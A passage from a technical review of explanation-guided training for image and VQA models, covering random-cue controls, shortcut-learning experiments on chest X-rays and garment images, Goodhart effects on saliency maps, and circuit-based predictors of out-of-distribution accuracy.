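HINT and SCR gained little or nothing here, while VISFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets. The improvement disappeared when VISFIS was given random cues. Its largest gain on shifted data was 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, compared with training that hid random regions. In-distribution accuracy also rose by 1.1 points over the same baseline. With LXMERT, a stronger model, the gain on shifted CLEVR-XAI data was only 1.1 points over ordinary training.

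The 10.5-point gap between human and random cues on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of the human cues, because the random ones did harm. Ying and colleagues randomised the cues for one loss at a time and traced most of the harm to Sufficiency. Randomising the cues for that loss alone cut accuracy from 43.8% to 36.7%, which removed the entire gain. The random masks stayed fixed throughout training. When a mask hides the object that a question is about, training the model to answer correctly anyway probably teaches it to guess from the question.

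Hiding different random regions each time is a fairer control, and it beat ordinary training by 2.3 points. About a third of VISFIS's 7.0-point gain over ordinary training therefore does not require human cues. Within VISFIS, at least, the Invariance loss did just as well with random cues as with human ones, at 44.2%. This matters for the rest of the literature because Invariance is the loss closest to the original gradient penalty on irrelevant pixels.

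The gain also varied with how the researchers split the data. On shifted data from three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI, VISFIS beat ordinary training by 2.4 to 3.4 points. On GQA, the cues helped most with 10,000 to 300,000 training questions, so some of the benefit may come from needing fewer labels.

### When a plausible explanation goes with a correct answer

Ying and colleagues then examined about 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI to find out why the cues helped. For faithful explanations, plausibility, or how well the explanation matched the human cues, was closely related to accuracy. The model was right about 12.5% of the time at the worst possible match and about 90% of the time at the best. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

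They suggest that guidance works by making faithful explanations more plausible. The pattern fits this but doesn't establish it, since an easy question could lead to both a correct answer and a sensible explanation. Comparing whole models gives less support. The correlation between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero, and VISFIS was more accurate than the ordinary model but had less plausible explanations.

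They also asked whether a developer without shifted data could use "right for the right reason" metrics to choose a model. These measure accuracy when the model is given only the important regions, stability when the unimportant regions change, and uncertainty when only unimportant regions remain. Across many UpDn models, in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy. The three metrics had correlations of 0.333, 0.157 and 0.021, and adding them to in-distribution accuracy lowered its correlation slightly, to 0.852. Such metrics may still describe a desirable property of a model, but here they did not help choose the one that would generalise best.

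### Faulty cues and faulty tests

HINT and SCR may also have failed because their cues were poor. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the object detector gave the model everything it needed to answer for only 30% of the GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a cue that points to the right place teaches the model to answer "cow" from a region described as a horse.

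Most methods also match cues to detected regions by location alone, which marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant. When Reich and Schultz also required the right content, the average fell to 2.6. More than half of the regions marked by location alone were therefore irrelevant, so the "human" cues in earlier experiments may have been closer to random ones than they appeared.

To correct this, they described each region in words, such as "brown cow", and used the dataset's annotations to fill in missing or wrong descriptions during training. They left the test inputs as the detector produced them but also scored the models separately on questions whose relevant objects the detector had described correctly. These are UpDn's accuracies on those questions in the shifted GQA test:

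| Guidance | Usual training | Corrected inputs, cues by location | Corrected inputs, cues by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92% | 62.54% | 62.54% |
| Attention alignment | 55.25% | 63.99% | 66.17% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 63.43% | 64.17% |
| SCR | 56.13% | 63.92% | 64.34% |
| VISFIS | 57.60% | 66.40% | 68.84% |

With the usual training, only VISFIS gained more than a fraction of a point. After both corrections, all four methods helped, including attention alignment, which earlier researchers had dismissed. VISFIS added 6.3 points, while correcting the inputs without any guidance added 6.6.

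Reich and Schultz did not report a version with random cues, so their results don't directly answer Shrestha and colleagues. The last two columns come close because they compare less accurate cues with more accurate ones for the same method and inputs. The more accurate cues did better in all four comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.4 points. This suggests that the content of the cues matters, although the two sets also differ in how many regions they mark and how they score them.

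The benefit did not carry over reliably to LXMERT or VQA-HAT. With LXMERT and the same corrections, VISFIS gained 2.8 points, SCR gained almost nothing and HINT lost 2.2. On VQA-HAT, the corrected version of VISFIS raised the share of questions where the model relied on the relevant objects from 8.4% to 18.7%, but accuracy stayed at 28.6%. Reich and Schultz point out that VQA-HAT has sparser annotations and more questions that need common sense, which makes it harder to define the relevant objects.

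Another problem is that a model can pass the usual shifted tests without using the relevant objects, as Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly on a shifted GQA test, but about two thirds of those answers did not depend properly on the relevant objects. On VQA-CP the proportion was about 72%. A gain on such a test, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned to use the relevant objects.

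Their replacement, GQA-AUG, keeps the question but changes the object in the model's input. If the answer was "cat", the relevant region now describes a dog and the correct answer becomes "dog". Guessing from the question rarely works, and UpDn answered only 3.7% of questions correctly without properly using the relevant objects. Its accuracy was 16.3% after ordinary training and 64.4% after training with corrected inputs, again without an explanation loss. Running HINT with human and random cues on this test would be more informative than repeating the comparison on VQA-CP.

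### Explanations that belong to another example

A similar control for written explanations pairs each training example with the explanation from a different example. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) used this control in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* with language models that produce a label followed by an explanation. They trained BART-large, an early language model, on 1,000 language-inference examples and averaged the results of five runs.

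On sentence pairs that people had edited to change the label, training on labels alone gave 71.2% accuracy. Adding the right explanations raised this by 1.8 points, while adding shuffled ones lowered it by 2.1. On examples where common word cues point to the wrong label, the right explanations raised accuracy by 2.0 points and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. On HANS, both kinds of explanation gave small gains, but accuracy stayed close to 50%. The content of the explanations therefore made a difference, but as with VISFIS, the nonsense explanations did harm, so they are not a neutral baseline.

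The same researchers tested whether the length of explanations affected accuracy on common-sense questions. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1. The second kind was about twice as long, so the researchers cut it to the maximum length of the first. Accuracy was still 5.3 points lower than with labels alone, so the extra length did not explain the drop. Ross, Peters and Marasović also found that the benefit of explanations was mostly limited to small training sets. With more data, training on explanations often made models rely more on misleading cues.

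### Controls for a study of guidance

To credit human rationales with a gain, researchers need to compare them with random rationales, using the same loss and choosing $\lambda$ just as carefully. If the random version does worse than ordinary training, as it did for VISFIS, they should measure the gain over ordinary training, because a comparison with the random version would count the harm done by random rationales as a benefit of human ones.

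Inverted masks are a more demanding test because they mark exactly the wrong evidence. On Rao and colleagues' synthetic bird images, guiding the network towards the background shifted its answers in the opposite direction from guiding it towards the bird. On VQA-CP, inverting the cues changed almost nothing. But inversion also changes how much of the image the loss affects. If the human mask covers 20% of the image, a penalty outside the mask applies to the other 80%, and inverting the mask reduces the penalised area to 20%.

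Size-matched masks avoid this problem because they have the same size and shape as the human masks but cover a different part of the picture. Using a mask from another image is easier, but photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so that mask may still cover much of the right object. The control would then work better than it should and make the human masks look less useful than they are.

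Training with a plain regulariser, such as weight decay or the penalty without cues, shows how much of the gain is possible without annotation. Training accuracy should be reported in the same table. If human and random cues lower it equally and raise accuracy on the shifted test equally, the gain probably comes just from fitting the training data less closely.

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to attend where people look. A control model received the same human attention maps, but paired with the wrong images. The correct maps brought the model's attention closer to people's on all five measures. They increased its preference for living things too, but about half of that increase also appeared with the mismatched maps.

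Accuracy did not change on ordinary, corrupted or out-of-distribution photographs, so there was no gain to test against the control. Knights presents this as alignment without loss of accuracy, but the training made this result likely because one loss term kept the network's final representation close to the original, and the layer that turns that representation into a label was frozen. A similar procedure on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7% and made its maps less like human ones.

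*VISER* (2026), on detecting fake irises, blurs hand-drawn annotations until they are as spread out as eye-tracking maps, so that the two sources can be compared without that difference. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses inverted annotations, but as training targets for the map of the opposite class. This raised AUC from 0.602 to 0.651 for synthetic faces but did not help with irises. The paper does not test a version that swaps the two targets, so it is unclear how much the annotations' content contributed.

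In an ablation, Hong and colleagues replaced learned masks with image brightness. This works much like an irrelevant-mask control, but they ran it only on in-distribution data. *Learning To Focus* (2026), on medical images, compares its method with ordinary training, training on images with blacked-out backgrounds, and a method that uses radiologists' masks. None of these baselines uses a random or inverted mask, so the comparison can't separate the value of the anatomical information from the effect of adding a penalty.

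## Whether better explanations and better generalisation go together

Few of the experiments so far measured both explanation quality and accuracy on shifted data for the same networks. Viviano and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues did, and found that guidance can raise accuracy on shifted data without bringing the explanation maps closer to the human masks, and can improve the maps with little change in accuracy. Accuracy rose mainly when a strong shortcut was located away from the object and stopped predicting the label in the test data. Both groups used shifted data to choose their settings, so a developer without such data should expect smaller gains.

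### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Many researchers in medical imaging treat a map centred on the right anatomy as a sign that a network will generalise, and Viviano and colleagues began with the same assumption. If it were true, guidance that raised accuracy under shift should also have improved the maps. They scored each map by keeping its brightest pixels, as many as the human mask contains, and calculating the IoU between those pixels and the mask. Because the two areas are the same size, an IoU of 0.62 means that about 77% of the kept pixels fall inside the mask.

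On synthetic images of crosses, networks with better explanation maps generally also had higher AUCs. The exception was networks trained only on masked images, which solved the task although their maps still highlighted the decoy box.

They then made two tests from real X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and the NIH's. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, and at test 90% came from the NIH. Because the hospitals' images differed in regions far from the lungs, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the view (whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front). The masks were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs. Both tests also had a version without the shortcut.

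The table gives averages over ten runs, and the IoU values are for input gradients. "Adversarial" is the method that trains a second network to tell masked images from whole ones.

| Training | Hospital shift, AUC | Hospital shift, IoU | No hospital shortcut, AUC | View shift, AUC | View shift, IoU | No view shortcut, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
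| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Under the hospital shift, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and the maps. But the networks trained on masked images had the highest AUC, even though their maps were slightly worse than those of the ordinary networks and highlighted the shoulders even more. Under the view shift, ActDiff more than tripled AUC, while its maps matched the masks no better than before. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

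Across the six methods, the rank correlation between AUC and IoU is about 0.4 under the hospital shift and −0.5 under the view shift. Six methods are too few for either figure to mean much, but the individual training runs showed no clear relationship on the real X-rays either. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether maps can reveal that a network has overfitted.

Under the view shift, GradMask's better map went with less harm from the shortcut. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, which means that it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, because it relied on the view. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 means that this error had mostly gone, although the network was still no better than guessing and therefore useless for diagnosis.

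ActDiff's result under the view shift is the study's most striking example of higher accuracy without better maps, but the ActDiff penalty may not have caused it. When the researchers allowed much smaller values of the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, the search settled on about $10^{-12}$, and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the masks are small, but this seems unlikely because a term multiplied by a trillionth barely changes the training gradients. The result more likely came from another part of the set-up, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and was almost 600 times smaller than in ordinary training.

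ActDiff's AUC was also oddly higher under the view shift (0.68) than without the shortcut (0.60), although a network that ignored the view should do about equally well on both. The researchers kept whichever stage of training scored best on validation images in which the view pointed to the wrong answer, as it did at test. On such images, a network that linked the view to disease in the opposite direction from the training data would have an AUC of about 0.90 from the view alone. The selection may therefore have favoured networks that happened to tend towards this reversed link. If so, the maps correctly showed no improvement, because the network was not using better evidence.

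Tuning also affects two other results in the table. The search chose the smallest allowed weight for the penalty of Ross and colleagues under both shifts, so these rows are weak evidence about a strong gradient penalty. ActDiff's fall in AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 without the hospital shortcut disappeared when the search could use smaller weights. Without the view shortcut, allowing smaller weights raised its AUC only from 0.60 to 0.61.

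### A benchmark with three shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues used garment pictures in which the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the subject of the background photograph or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the garment type in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, and in 10% of the shifted test images, which is chance for ten types. They trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

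The four VISFIS losses were tested separately and together. Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the mask to change the input, while Invariance and Alignment train the input gradient. Each network was scored for accuracy on shifted data, reliance on the garment rather than the shortcut, plausibility and faithfulness.

The Sufficiency loss, which trains the network on the garment alone, raised accuracy on shifted data the most, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points. The Invariance and Alignment losses raised it by at most 1.6 points on average, and the Uncertainty loss rarely helped. Using all four losses together did not produce the sum of their separate gains, and it often lowered accuracy on data where the shortcut still held.

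The results for reliance were similar. Sufficiency most consistently shifted the ResNet18's reliance from the shortcut towards the garment, especially when the shortcut was the square or a strongly correlated background. So its accuracy gains probably came from better use of the evidence and not just from a looser fit to the training data.

The order reversed for plausibility. Invariance and Alignment raised the share of the map inside the garment by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it only modestly. The gains were clearest for maps calculated from gradients, the kind these losses had trained, and weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. Part of the improvement was therefore specific to gradient-based maps.

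To measure faithfulness, the researchers deleted pixels in 20 steps and checked after each step whether the network still predicted the same class. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the prediction survives step $i$ when the most important pixels go first, and 0 if it changes. Let $L_i$ be the same for deletion that starts with the least important pixels. The score is

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3,$$

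where $n$ is the number of steps. The weight $w_i$ favours the early steps: it is 1 at the first step and one eighth at the eleventh of 20. A faithful map scores high because deleting its brightest pixels soon changes the prediction, while deleting its darkest pixels leaves the prediction alone.

This score did not track accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and Alignment only sometimes raised it for gradient maps of the ResNet18. Sufficiency often lowered the score, even where it had improved accuracy and reliance. The transformer's scores rose more often, perhaps because several started lower.

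### When guidance raised accuracy

In the benchmark, gains appeared mainly when the shortcut was strong. They were small when the correlation was weak, and none of the losses made a noteworthy difference on pictures without a shortcut. If an ordinary network makes little use of a shortcut, training on explanations has little to correct. The pretrained transformer also had less room for improvement than the ResNet18 because it was more accurate to begin with.

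Sufficiency's gains also depended on the shortcut being separable from the object. Hiding everything but the garment removes the square and the background completely, but not the tint, which also colours the garment. With the tint, Sufficiency's gains were weaker and less consistent, and the losses that train the map came closer to matching Sufficiency, although their own gains were small.

The X-ray results partly fit this pattern. Some of the differences between hospitals were at the edges of the image, where the circular mask could exclude them. A change of view affects how the whole torso looks, including the lungs, so no mask can remove it. The gains under the hospital shift held up better than those under the view shift when shifted data was no longer used for tuning.

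Finally, the shortcut has to stop working on the test data. When the X-rays contained no shortcut, only GradMask did better than ordinary training, by 0.01, and several methods did considerably worse. In the benchmark, gains on shifted data often came with losses on familiar data.

A developer can check two of these conditions before training a guided model. Training a classifier on the background alone shows how well the background predicts the label, and training one on the object alone shows whether the object provides enough evidence without the background. The developer cannot yet check whether the shortcut will fail, because that depends on data they have not seen.

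### Choosing settings without shifted data

Viviano and colleagues tested how much their results depended on shifted validation images. They gave the validation images the same correlation as the training images, set $\lambda$ to 1 for every method that uses it, and trained five networks per method. Under the hospital shift, masked images still raised test AUC from 0.64 to 0.78, and GradMask raised it to 0.74. Under the view shift, every method scored below 0.5, and ActDiff lost its earlier gain, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.37 for ordinary training.

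Training on masked images gave the highest test AUC but the lowest validation AUC under both shifts, so a developer choosing by validation AUC would have rejected the best method both times. The experiment still relied partly on shifted data, because its learning rates came from the original search.

The masked-image result under the hospital shift is therefore the study's most reliable example of better generalisation without better maps. The method has no $\lambda$ to tune, the gain remained when the validation data contained the shortcut, and the maps in the main experiment were no better than those of ordinary networks.

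Oracle selection means choosing a model using test-domain data. The main results of both studies depend on it, although Viviano and colleagues used separate images for validation and testing. *DomainBed*, a widely used set of tests for new domains, recommends clearly labelling such results, according to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022).

Dembinsky and colleagues report accuracy on the same shifted test images that they used to choose $\lambda$, although an appendix mentions using the validation set for that choice. Choosing $\lambda$ on the test images inflates the gains. If the five values they tried were equally good and their measured accuracies varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five would look about 1.2 points better than it was. Averaging over datasets does not remove this bias, because they chose $\lambda$ the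 same way on each one. Without the bias, an average gain of 1.6 points could shrink considerably, while a gain of 4.8 points would be less affected in proportion. They tried the same number of values for each individual loss, so the bias should affect the ranking of the losses less than the size of their gains.

A few examples without the shortcut may not be enough for reliable tuning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods with 800 training images and 200 validation images. On most of their datasets, each group that contradicted the shortcut had only eight training and two validation images. If a developer chooses settings by average accuracy over the four groups, one of those validation images can change the score by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations,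 which often had plenty of such images for validation, overestimated how robust these methods would be in practice.

Even so, they found that explanation-based methods generally did better than GroupDRO and another established method that doesn't use explanations. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped to develop. A generative model changes an image until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. For example, a photograph labelled "smiling" keeps that label if only the watermark has changed. Like CAIPI, CFKD changes the training data instead of the map.

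CFKD also provides a way to choose settings without shifted data. The rate at which the teacher agrees that the class has changed should rise as the classifier stops relying on the shortcut. In these experiments, however, the teacher was an unbiased model standing in for a human expert. A developer who already has such a model has less need to correct the biased one.

Developers can also look for the shift inside the validation data. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses an ordinary model's predictions to divide the validation examples of each class into two sets. On datasets with shortcuts, the share of minority examples differed between the two sets by 28.7 percentage points on average. The developer then picks the model that does best on its worse set, without labelling the shortcut. This can work only if some validation examples contradict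 the shortcut. With two images per group, the estimate would still be very rough.

### Goodhart's law and the map

Dembinsky and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it directly. In an ordinary network, a map that highlights the garment is some evidence that the network uses the garment. When training optimises the map directly, the map may change more than the network's use of evidence does.

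One of their cases shows how this can happen even when guidance partly works. They trained a ResNet18 with all four losses on pictures where the coloured square matched the garment 95% of the time. Shifted accuracy rose, the network became better at recognising garments alone and worse at guessing from the square alone, and the maps moved towards the garment, but they also became less faithful. The researchers suggest that the maps changed more than the network's behaviour did. Suppose the square's share of the prediction fell from 80% to 50%, while its share of the map fell from 80% to 10%. The network would have improved, but the map would leave out most of its remaining reliance on the square.

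The small effect on accuracy may have other causes. The Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the transformer, so it may have been too weak. However, small values of $\lambda$ already changed the maps, and larger ones added little. All the map training also used input gradients, which can be near zero even where a network depends on a shortcut, so training on a different kind of map might have changed the networks' behaviour more.

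Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is artificial and that natural shortcuts may behave differently. They tuned the combined method's weights one loss at a time, so their results may understate how well it can perform. They think training the map can still be useful when the target has a causal basis, and they don't treat their results as a case against explanation guidance in general.

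One suggestion is to expose the Goodhart problem more clearly by training networks towards deliberately uninformative explanations. If the explanation map moves to the wrong place but the network's behaviour doesn't change with it, the map no longer reflects that behaviour. An earlier experiment on cracks in metal tried something similar.

### A target derived from physics

In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained segmentation networks, which label pixels instead of whole pictures, to mark the tip of a growing crack in an aluminium sheet. The input is a map of how far each point on the metal's surface has moved under load. Ordinary networks tended to rely on the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts.

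Fracture mechanics may offer better evidence. Stress concentrates around the tip of a crack in a pattern given by a known series. The leading term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$ at distance $r$ from the tip, so it halves when the distance quadruples. The same law applies to other specimens.

Talies and colleagues made two targets from this stress field. The first is 1 where the stress exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the second fades gradually. As controls, they made two misleading targets, one with a bright square in a corner and the other with two bright corners that fade out. After 30 rounds of ordinary training, they added a cosine loss between the target and a map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They trained ten networks for each target and ten without guidance.

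The validation images came from the same experiment as the training images. The shifted images came from a much larger specimen under different loads and had no labels, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. They instead reported reliability, the share of images in which the network marked exactly one connected patch. Their faithfulness test adds noise to the most important pixels first and measures how much of the original prediction remains, so lower scores are better.

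| Target for the map | Validation loss (lower is better) | Reliability on shifted images | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Stress field, two levels | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The two-level stress target gives the strongest support for the idea that better explanations and better generalisation go together. It improved all three measures over training without guidance, and the gain in reliability was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$). Talies and colleagues selected networks by their score on the familiar validation images, so the gain did not depend on using shifted images for selection.

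The gradual stress target is nearly as strong a case against a link between better explanations and better generalisation. It comes from the same physics as the other stress target and produced the most faithful maps, but it had the lowest reliability on shifted images, with large differences between runs. Combined, the networks from both stress targets were not significantly more reliable than networks trained without guidance ($p = 0.38$). A causally grounded target is therefore not enough by itself, and the paper does not explain why two such similar targets gave such different results.

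The results with misleading targets support the Goodhart reading. Guided training moved the maps towards the corners, though they matched the corners less closely than other maps matched the stress field. The networks still found crack tips about as well as those without guidance. Their maps became less faithful during training, as the score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.47 to 0.59 with one corner as the target and from 0.52 to 0.55 with two. With the stress targets, faithfulness improved. Training can thus push a map towards evidence that the network hardly uses, but a target that marks useful evidence may make the map match the network's behaviour more closely.

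Reliability is only a rough substitute for accuracy, since a network that marked one patch in the wrong place every time would score 1. The stress targets also give away part of the answer. The researchers positioned them using hand-marked crack tips, so the loss contains the tip's rough location, spread over a much larger area than the few pixels in the label. A plain disc centred on the tip would give similar information without the physics. Neither corner target gives this information, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the stress pattern from that of a larger hint about location.

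### Maps and circuits as predictors

Even if training on maps is unreliable, maps may still help to diagnose a network that wasn't trained to produce good ones. OSCAR, a method developed by Achara and colleagues, compares maps over a whole dataset without human masks. It divides images into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes each region's median rank across the test set. It does this for three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the possible shortcut, such as the patient's sex. If the first network's ranking is closer to the sex classifier's than the balanced network's is, the first network may be using sex as a shortcut.

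On celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations reflected how strongly the shortcut was associated with the label in the training data. Weakening the suspect regions at test time also reduced the gap in accuracy for the worst-served group. These results are more encouraging than those of Viviano and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. A map can contain information about a shortcut even if its overlap with a human mask doesn't predict accuracy. OSCAR also needs labels for the suspected shortcut and enough data to train a balanced network.

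Other researchers look inside the network for signs of generalisation. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a circuit for each class, which is a small part of the network that carries the computation for that class. They then compare circuits between domains, such as photographs and sketches. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, their score is

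$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

Suppose the dog circuits of two domains have a similarity of 0.9 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.2 and 0.3. The score is then $0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55$. It is high when a network uses similar circuits for the same class across domains and different circuits for different classes.

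Across 48 models trained on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a domain left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best of three common measures that compare activations. This is good evidence that how a network computes its answer is related to how well it generalises. The score does not use human rationales, so the result does not show that the computation has to match one.

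Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their score ranks models correctly once it averages over enough domains, but the proof assumes that a model with higher shifted accuracy always has a higher average score. The evidence for a relationship between circuits and generalisation therefore comes mainly from the experiments. The 48 models ranged from simple networks to a vision transformer, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between strong and weak designs. The score could also be compared with in-distribution accuracy, another simple predictor, which tracked shifted accuracy closely in Ying and colleagues' experiments.
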